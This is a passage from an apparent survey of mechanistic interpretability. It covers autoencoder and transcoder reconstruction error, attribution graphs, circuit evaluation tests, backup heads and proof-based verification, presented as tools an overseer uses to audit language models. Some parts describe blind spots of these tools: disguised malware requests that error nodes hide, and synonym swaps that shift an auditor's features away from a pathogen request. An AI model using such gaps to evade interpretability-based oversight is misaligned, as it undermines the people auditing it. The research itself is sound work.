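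A feature may also be narrower than its name suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary tends to reduce the error, but it also splits one recognisable idea into many entries.

### How much is left over

The usual measure of the remainder is the fraction of variance unexplained:

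FVU = (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation and both sums run over many tokens. If the activations have an average squared length of 100 about their mean, and the average squared error is 20, then 0.2 of the variance is unexplained. The figure looks small partly because it uses squares. In terms of ordinary length, the error is about √20, or 4.5, compared with 10 for the activations.

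Some software computes the ratio of squared error to squared length for each token and then averages the ratios. Suppose one token has a squared length of 100 and a squared error of 20, and another has a squared length of 4 and a squared error of 2. Dividing the total squared error by the total squared length gives 22/104, or 0.21, but averaging the two ratios, 0.2 and 0.5, gives 0.35. Two published scores are therefore comparable only if they were computed with the same formula.

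If the errors were pure noise, the activations would not help to predict them. Engels and colleagues tested this with 247,000 activations from text, using models from Google and Meta. They fitted a linear formula on 150,000 of the activations to predict the error vector, then tested it on the rest. It explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half. A similar formula for the size of the error explained 70 to 95 percent of its variation.

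In the worked case, a typical autoencoder's squared error of 20 would split into 10 that a linear formula can predict and 10 that it cannot. Engels and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active features. Larger dictionaries had less linear error, but in the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. If that pattern holds, no dictionary with the same number of active features, however large, would bring the worked case below 0.1. Their fitted trend levels off above this floor, so some linear error would remain too.

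### What the error may consist of

Engels and colleagues suggest three sources for the unexplained remainder. Some features are missing because the dictionary has not learned them. The activations may also have a dense component, which no short sum of directions can reproduce. Finally, the autoencoder makes mistakes by getting a direction or a strength slightly wrong. The researchers think the linear part of the remainder is mostly missing features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part is mostly the autoencoder's mistakes.

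To test this, they treated an autoencoder's own reconstructions as if they were activations, because they knew which directions those contained. They removed some directions from the dictionary, then added noise to the input to imitate a dense component, or to the output to imitate mistakes. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. The method did not work on sums of random directions, so it seems to depend on structure in real dictionaries.

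They also trained new autoencoders on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 0.59 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.54 for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points harder to interpret. These differences fit the hypothesis but are small. In another experiment, they kept the dictionary and used a slower procedure to search for better feature strengths. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear part does consist of mistakes, most of them may come from the dictionary's directions rather than the encoder, and some of what looks opaque in the model may come from the autoencoder used to study it.

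Larger dictionaries also fail on the same text as smaller ones. A larger autoencoder's squared error on each token was roughly a small autoencoder's squared error on that token multiplied by a constant, which was the same for every token. This makes sense if the dense component and the mistakes, which make up most of the error once the dictionary has learned the common features, hardly depend on dictionary size. If a small dictionary reconstructs a passage badly, switching to a larger one will probably not solve the problem.

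### What the error does in the model

Because a large error might not affect the output, Engels and colleagues tested its effect by replacing the activations in one layer of Gemma-2-9B with their reconstruction and running the rest of the pass. This raised the loss. Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, though the linear part may have helped slightly more. Both parts therefore affect the model's predictions.

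Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about how harmful these errors are. Gurnee found that replacing activations with their reconstruction raises the loss more than moving them the same distance in a random direction. When later researchers instead moved activations along the difference between two real activations, the gap disappeared. The later comparison is fairer because most random directions probably have little effect on the model's output.

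A preliminary study of grammar in Gemma-2-2B suggests that the errors can contain information about the particular prompt. The correct verb is "go" after "The girls that the assistants hate" and "goes" after "The girl that the assistants hate". When the researchers removed the errors from the residual stream, the features they had identified no longer did the task well. When they moved only the errors from one version of the sentence into the other, the model shifted towards the verb that fits the sentence the errors came from. General damage to the activations could explain why removing the errors hurts performance, but not why moving them favours a particular verb. The errors therefore seem to include part of the mechanism.

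### Converting loss into compute

Researchers often report how much of the loss an autoencoder recovers:

1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with activations removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with the reconstruction is 3, and the loss with the activations set to zero is 13. The score is 1 − (3 − 2)/(13 − 2) = 1 − 1/11, or about 91 percent. It is high mainly because the baseline is a completely broken model. Some interpretability researchers therefore prefer to estimate how much training computation would produce a model as good as the one using the reconstruction.

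They argue that the same rise in loss can correspond to very different amounts of damage. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 and a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 both reduce the typical probability of the right token by about 39 percent. But a model improves from 5.0 to 4.5 early in training, by learning a few common patterns, whereas improving from 2.0 to 1.5 requires learning many rarer ones. Suppose the loss is proportional to 1/C^0.1, where C is the compute. A model with a loss of 2.0 would then need (1.5/2.0)¹⁰, or about 6 percent, of the compute of a model with a loss of 1.5, while a model with a loss of 5.0 would need (4.5/5.0)¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the compute of one with a loss of 4.5. The exponent is invented. Real loss curves also flatten towards a floor, because real text is never fully predictable, and this makes the contrast larger.

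*Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4, where inserting an autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. That increase came from one autoencoder, and researchers need several to trace a circuit through several layers.

The conversion requires a reliable curve for a family of models, which is hard to fit. It also doesn't measure legibility, because a dictionary made of the network's own neurons would reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. An autoencoder with a poor compute score can still help someone find a particular feature. The objection matters most for claims about coverage, because an autoencoder that loses most of the rare features can still have a low loss.

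Researchers have since found ways to reduce the damage. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a short extra round of training, which also rewards the autoencoder for preserving the model's output, closes much of the gap in loss. The method in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* instead makes small changes to the language model so that it works better with the autoencoder. This also narrows the gap, but the features then describe the changed model, so the method helps an overseer only if the developer uses that model too.

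### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) addresses this with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder replaces the layer's neurons with a larger set of features, each of which is rarely active.

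With attention held fixed, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a weight. If the strength is 3 and the weight is 0.4, the earlier feature adds 1.2 to the total that determines whether the later one becomes active. When both features are at the same token, the part of the weight that bypasses attention is the same for every input, so it may reveal general rules. The full list of these weights is hard to read, however, because it includes large weights that probably have no effect on what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues found such weights between features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

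A model often repeats the same feature in layer after layer to strengthen it. Given an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗ z₁ + D₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗ zₗ

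Here ŷₗ is the predicted MLP output of layer l, zₖ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and Dₖ→ₗ holds their directions for layer l. The cross-layer version reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in the first layer.

Replacing every MLP layer with these predictions gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small 18-layer transformer on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. This left out the easy cases. The replacement's top choice matched the original's on half of these prompts. Haiku, a production model, was harder to capture, even though its largest transcoder had 30 million features, three times as many as the small model's. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for the small model, and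 it needed 235 active features per token, compared with 88.

### Attribution graphs and error nodes

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They record the transcoder's error at each layer and token, add it back as a constant, and reuse the attention patterns from the original pass. These corrections guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

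An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the errors. Each arrow has a number for how much the first node directly adds to the second. For example, a feature might receive 2.0 from one feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from an error node, so an eighth of its total of 4.0 is unexplained. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, since nobody knows what produced them.

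Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favour "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that skips the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Texas is an intermediate step. In other experiments, however, Ameisen and colleagues often found that setting a feature to zero was not enough to change the output, and they had to set it to a negative multiple of its normal strength. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

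A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers remove the nodes with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure the cost with a completeness score, the share of the input to influential nodes that does not come from error nodes. Removed nodes count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade was:

| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
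|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The 55-node version uses the default setting. Most people would prefer to read 27 nodes, but over 40 percent of the relevant input would then be missing.

The completeness score counts partial explanations. A stricter score counts only influence that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt. If error nodes supply 20 percent of the input at each of three steps, 0.8³, or 51 percent, of the influence traces back to the prompt. In a real graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the completeness score was 0.80 and the stricter score was 0.61.

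Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They admit that this is hard to quantify and that the examples they published are successes. In one failed case, Haiku refused a request for malware whose spelling the user had scrambled. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model had refused. Transcoders learn from typical text, so they are likely to do worst on unusual text, including the disguised requests that an overseer would most want to understand.

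### Adding attention to the graphs

The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they do not explain why a head attended to one word and not another, which is sometimes all that needs explaining. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", not why a head attended to that word.

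Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their two residual streams together through a table of weights, M. If a sparse autoencoder rewrites each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢ · M d′ⱼ) + terms with constants and errors

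The plain symbols refer to the position that attends, and the marked symbols refer to the position it attends to. With 60 active features at each position, there are 3,600 pairs with one feature from each, and the researchers examine the largest.

For the "Sally" prompt, some heads copy information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", marking "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads then attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could read at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

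Using the method, the researchers also found a mechanism they had not expected. When Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend strongly if the colour fits the object, and others if it clashes. Haiku does not seem to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

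In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features at 1945 that drew the model's attention to that option. Error nodes still hid the inputs from other words, so they could not find out how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct. The new graphs also use autoencoders in place of transcoders, so the effects of one feature on another through MLP layers are no longer simple products. The graphs do not automatically show why a head gave little attention to the other words, although the attention each word receives depends on the others. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, proposes another method but still describes the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token.

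### Mechanisms that the network does not use

A small error does not guarantee that a transcoder works in the same way as the layer it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list. It uses two neurons for each number:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A transcoder trained on random lists recovered almost exactly these neurons.

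Olah then set 5 percent of the training inputs to the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a feature that becomes active on p and outputs p, as if the network had memorised that list. But the network processes p like any other input, using three neurons. The penalty on activity favours the memorising feature because it reproduces the network's output with one active feature instead of three.

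Slightly increasing the first number in p changes only the network's first output, but it changes all three outputs of the memorising feature, which responds to all three numbers together. When Olah added a penalty for this kind of mismatch during training, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary and thinks transcoders for real models should not perfectly match the models' responses to small input changes, because superposition blurs those responses.

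*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a different fault. Its toy network takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a separate first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that give "true", and these features wrote the final answer directly. The training objective encourages this because an active feature can contribute to later layers with little extra penalty, while a new feature in a later layer adds to the penalty.

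The network computes an intermediate result and uses it, but someone who studied only the transcoder would conclude that it looks up memorised cases. The lookup features in Haiku's addition also come from a cross-layer transcoder, so the case for them depends on the interventions in Haiku itself.

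## Testing whether a simplified account matches the real mechanism

The cross-layer transcoder that memorised four cases reproduced every output but misdescribed the network's mechanism. Circuits and written rules can fail in the same way, so researchers need tests that check more than the output on ordinary inputs. The standard tests come from a study of one small language task, and several later critics have tested their objections on the circuit from that study.

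### Three tests for a circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The paper identified a circuit of 26 heads that follows a three-step rule: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The heads that do the last step are called name movers.

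Let F be the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many prompts. F(M) is the score of the full model and F(C) the score of the circuit, with every head outside the circuit set to an average activation. C \ K means the circuit without the parts in K. The three tests are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
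- Minimality: for every part v, |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| should be large for at least one set K.

The circuit should do the task as well as the model, its performance should change in the same way as the model's when the same parts are removed from both, and it should contain no parts the task doesn't need. The circuit's score was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it reproduces 87 percent of the model's performance. Every head passed the test for the third criterion, minimality, though some changed the score by only about 1 percent.

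Faithfulness also depends on how much of the model the experimenter leaves active. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the chosen parts, which is a weaker test than keeping only the connections included in the explanation.

### Two parts that can each give the answer

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, and each can produce the right answer without the other. The score is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

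| Parts removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Suppose a model can do a task with either of two parts, A or B, but not without both. Someone who removes one part at a time sees no change and wrongly marks both as unimportant. A faithfulness test does not show that B is missing from a circuit containing only A, because that circuit scores 1, the same as the model. A completeness test does, because removing A from both lowers the circuit's score to 0 and leaves the model's at 1. A minimality test on a circuit with both parts shows that A matters only if the experimenter removes B first.

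Testing a circuit with subsets of its parts removed takes one extra experiment when there are two parts. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the full model produced small gaps between their scores. When they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original score. The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of the test, and most of the sets that reveal the failure have no obvious meaning. A smaller circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, so the faithfulness measure did not reveal that it left out even more.

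Although incomplete, the account correctly predicted that the model would make more errors if both names occurred twice. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one on 23 percent of prompts, up from 0.7 percent. When they repeated the other name instead, the rate was 0.4 percent.

### Networks that compensate for damage

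GPT-2 small has three main attention heads, called name movers, that copy a name to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the model's score fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers". They suspected that the backups resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing.

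In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a model with seven billion weights that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they measured how much each layer adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers may also depend on the missing output.

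Ablating a layer can understate its contribution because later layers compensate. A later attention layer often contributes more after the ablation, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lower it by less when the ablation has already reduced it. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that adds 2.0 to the logit would appear to add only 0.6.

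It isn't clear that anything takes over in such cases. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent backup was at work all along, opposing a signal, and that removing the signal merely releases the opposition. An ordinary ablation compares two states, so it can't distinguish a part that switches on from one that always responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal by degrees. Their models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. At a dose λ of 1, these neurons keep their normal signal. At 0 they carry no information about the verdict, and at −1 they carry the opposite signal. The contribution of a later part r was close to a straight line:

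Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

A part with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model, against the verdict, and +1 when the signal is removed. The part follows the same formula in both cases, but an ablation would show a rise of 3 and suggest that a backup had become active.

Of 81 later parts, 68 had slopes that differed reliably from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the half doses with a median error of 9 percent of each part's range. A switch with a threshold would not usually produce such lines, so this is good evidence against such switches on the true-or-false task. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts because their weights favour or suppress words about truth, and on the Mary and John task only seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule. True backups may well exist elsewhere. Whether later parts act as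 backups or respond linearly, a single ablation gives the wrong value for the part it removes.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, offer a practical repair. They remove the main parts, S, and then measure how much the effect of removing each other part, u, has grown:

growth(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present

In the two-part example, B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 1 once A is removed, so its growth is 1. An irrelevant part has a growth of 0. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the heads they found to the circuit reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

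The method needs a modest amount of compute, because the number of runs grows with the number of parts, not the number of subsets. But someone has to know what to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the method ranked the backups worse than chance. Half of the incompleteness also remained.

### Right answers without the mistakes

GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on fewer than one prompt in a hundred, so a circuit can match its answers on almost every prompt without reproducing any of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. When activations outside the circuit were replaced with their averages, Wang's circuit and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit matched 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the model's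 right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its mistakes.

Wang's circuit matched 99.5 percent of the model's right answers but only 15.2 percent of its mistakes. The model made 884 mistakes in 100,000 prompts, so the circuit agreed with it on about 98.8 percent of prompts. An overseer who saw only that figure would think the account nearly perfect, even though it fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes, which are the cases an overseer cares about.

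Faithfulness can exceed 1 when reported as a ratio, as in the arithmetic study. One circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested scored 1.49. According to *Circuit Condensation* (2026), such scores probably occur because ablating everything outside a circuit can also remove pathways that interfere with the task. The circuit then performs the task better than the full model does, which makes it a worse description of the model.

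A circuit may match a smaller share of a model's mistakes than of its right answers simply because mistakes are close calls, which any small disturbance could flip. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with right answers that were equally close. The gap remained for every circuit on the Mary and John task, but not on a set of hard science questions. There, a circuit with 2 percent of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B matched 80 percent of the model's right answers and 54.9 percent of its wrong ones, but only 46.7 percent of the right answers that were equally close, so it matches close calls poorly whether the model is right or wrong.

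Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing errors by searching for heads to add to Wang's circuit, choosing each head together with the position in the sentence where it acts. With 63 additions, the circuit's agreement with the full model on mistakes rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on fresh prompts, and its agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on mistakes to 41.3 percent at best.

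The additions also revealed one cause of the mistakes: the object being given, which plays no part in the three-step rule, affects which name the model outputs. Of the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced, 107 disappeared when the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object (a bone, for instance) with the information they would take from "snack". Explaining the errors requires a much longer account. Nobody has summarized the 63 additions in a single sentence, as "Output the name that occurs once" summarizes the rule.

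### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

A program that searches for circuits needs a score to choose between them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness is a reliable score for choosing between two circuits of equal size. Their main score compared each circuit's full set of output probabilities with the model's on 100 prompts. They then counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on 100 other prompts, except on one task, which asks for a later year, where they counted valid answers. They tested circuits found by four automatic methods on four language tasks. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs.

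The losses were small, averaging between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. One point is a single prompt in the test set, so many of these pairs were close to ties. Both measurements can also be correct when a circuit matches the probabilities better and the top answers slightly worse. The losses were much larger when the experimenters set the missing signals to zero instead of taking them from another prompt. On the task about years, the score was then wrong on 53 percent of pairs that they had made by editing a published circuit, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

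Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replaced signals. The parts of a circuit normally receive input from the rest of the model, and a circuit may score well because it happens to tolerate the substitutes. They took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the real signals outside the circuits, making up to 50 attempts per pair. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher, including on prompts not used in the search, but a search of that size might also reverse some correct rankings. Their measure of which circuit is better also involves replaced signals, so it does not purely measure what the circuit does inside the intact model.

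Restoring signals cannot be a routine fix, because the search requires knowing in advance which circuit is better. Using several scores helps more. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits, all three scores tried by Geng and colleagues ranked the worse circuit higher. The difference was five points or more in only 144 of those cases. A researcher who avoids zeros, uses more than one score and checks the answers on new prompts will seldom make a large error of this kind.

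### Agreement at a single point

Two different procedures can agree on one input by accident. Doubling and squaring both turn 2 into 4, but they turn 3 into 6 and 9 respectively. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, warn that a circuit may likewise match the model on the sampled prompt but compute something different on other prompts. They offer this as a conceptual explanation, illustrated with a sketch, for an odd result. On one prompt about singular and plural verbs, a circuit with 31 connections had an error of 0.267. The error rose to around 80 as they added connections, although a fuller circuit should resemble the model more closely.

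The way they calculate the error explains much of its size:

U = |1 − Q_C / Q_M|

Q_M is how far the model's preference for the right verb form shifts when the noun changes between singular and plural, and Q_C is the same shift for the circuit. If the model's shift is 0.002 and the circuit's is 0.042, U is 20, although the shifts differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that the extreme errors came mostly from prompts where the model's shift was close to zero. They recommend adding up the shifts over many prompts before dividing, which deals with both the small denominators and the accidental matches.

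A model may use different circuits for differently phrased prompts, and averaging over prompts doesn't solve this problem. When Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the phrasing of the sentence, and the groups shared almost no connections. Two different sets of connections could still carry out the same steps, so testing one prompt's circuit on another gives stronger evidence of whether the method differs. They did this for one pair of differently phrased sentences. On the second sentence, the model favoured the plural verb by 0.12 in probability, while the circuit from the first sentence favoured the singular by 0.22.

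Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in endless ways. They also tested the sparse models that OpenAI trained to be easy to read, on tasks that included closing quotation marks. Circuits for different kinds of code shared on average about 31 percent of their connections in one sparse model, and 37 percent in a comparable ordinary model. These circuits were far larger than the handful of connections in OpenAI's own example, so the result does not refute that example. But anyone relying on the quotation-mark rule should check it on each kind of code. Researchers who make a claim about a circuit should state which phrasings they tested it on.

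### Simplified copies on unfamiliar inputs

The same weakness affects accounts that simplify a whole model. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on controlled tasks such as matching nested brackets. They simplified the models' internal representations by keeping only a few directions or by grouping similar vectors. The simplified copies matched the originals closely on familiar data but less closely on data that differed systematically from it. On the new cases, the copies sometimes failed where the originals succeeded and sometimes did better than the originals.

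If training examples rarely nest brackets more than ten deep, a direction that matters only at greater depths hardly varies across them, so a method that keeps only the most variable directions will discard it. Similarly, the rules that imitated a medical network predicted its diagnoses worst for unusual patients.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that the features sparse autoencoders and transcoders identify in a text can change when its wording changes but its meaning does not. In the paper's opening example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen concern pathogens. After a synonym swap, they concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. When one word was replaced with a synonym in GPT-2, roughly 11 of the autoencoder's 20 strongest features remained, averaged over layers, compared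 with 17 or 18 in the larger Gemma 2 2B.

Some of this instability belongs to the model. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word after 21 percent of the single-word swaps. To separate the two sources, Ladner and Althoff measure how far the replacement can stray from the layer it replaces. For a transcoder T, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

every entry of MLP(h) − T(h) lies between −δ and δ, for all h in a region

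The region contains the activations for the original sentence and its rewordings, along with every point between them. A verification program computes an upper bound on δ, the largest difference between the original component and its replacement anywhere in the region, so the result holds even for inputs that nobody has run. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound, and the true value lies between the two. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in the later layers, which means that the replacements are worse there and that the rise is not due to a weak verifier.

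Despite the paper's title, its results don't prove that interpretability is impossible, and it includes a repair. Retraining a GPT-2 autoencoder to perform well over whole regions reduced the proven bound by about 90 percent and left fewer features active. But the verifier could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features when the text was reworded. A tight bound on the error therefore doesn't ensure a stable list of features.

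### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests whether the parts left out of an account are needed, but not whether the remaining parts work as described. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test, *Causal Scrubbing*, which requires specifying what each part responds to. The experimenter then replaces each part's activation with one from a different input that should be equivalent for that part.

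Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59 would make a good test case. If one group of features depends only on the last digits, the experimenter can replace its activations with those from 86 + 19. If another group depends only on approximate size, its activations can come from 34 + 61. The experimenter replaces all activations that are irrelevant under the account with ones from random sums. All the replacements are made in the same run, and if the account is right, the model should still answer 95. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered, calculated as for autoencoders, except that the baseline is a model whose outputs are unrelated to its inputs.

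This test is demanding to set up because a researcher has to make a claim about every part. It also needs many runs, since each replaced activation may depend on earlier activations that also need replacing. A correct account might score badly if activations from different inputs don't work together, which is again the problem of substitute signals. A useless account can get a perfect score. If a researcher claims that every part depends on the entire input, the test allows no replacements and nothing changes. Someone still has to judge separately whether the account is short enough to count as an explanation.

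### Proofs built from an explanation

A proof can cover every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that output the largest number in a short list. With 64 possible numbers and a list of four, there are 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works.

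An explanation can shorten the proof. If the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a proof can examine how strongly attention favours one number over another for only 4,096 ordered pairs. It must then show that the rest of the computation can't overturn the result. The proof yields a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is lower than the true accuracy if the explanation leaves a lot out. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and a more faithful understanding gave a higher guaranteed accuracy.

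Such a proof accounts for any backup or rare phrasing, because it has to put a bound on the effect of everything the explanation omits. This also makes the proof require a lot of computation. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 small terms, each of which can move a logit up or down by as much as 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.3. Without more information about the terms, the proof has to allow for a total of 10, which may be enough to change any answer. Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of such patternless errors as a main obstacle to larger proofs.

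Later work has extended the method to slightly more complex networks. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact account of an MLP layer that earlier proofs would have had to check case by case. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine two reorderings of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Its proof ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the trained networks. Earlier explanations of the same networks yielded no useful guarantee, although they had passed other tests. For language models, Ladner and Althoff's bounds apply to one layer at a time, because current verification programs cannot track a region of inputs through the whole model.

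## Whether the opacity lies in the network or in the tools

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they believed that most single neurons are unreadable. If they were right, a network's own parts are opaque, and people have to study it through a substitute that may be inaccurate. Otherwise, some of the opacity came from the researchers' tools. In the autumn of 2026, researchers argued in several studies that the neurons of large language models are much easier to read than most in the field had thought. Others disputed the measurements and the conclusions drawn from them.

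### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

The InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars became the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things, but neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in the 2023 study scored 0 out of a possible 14, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Also in 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

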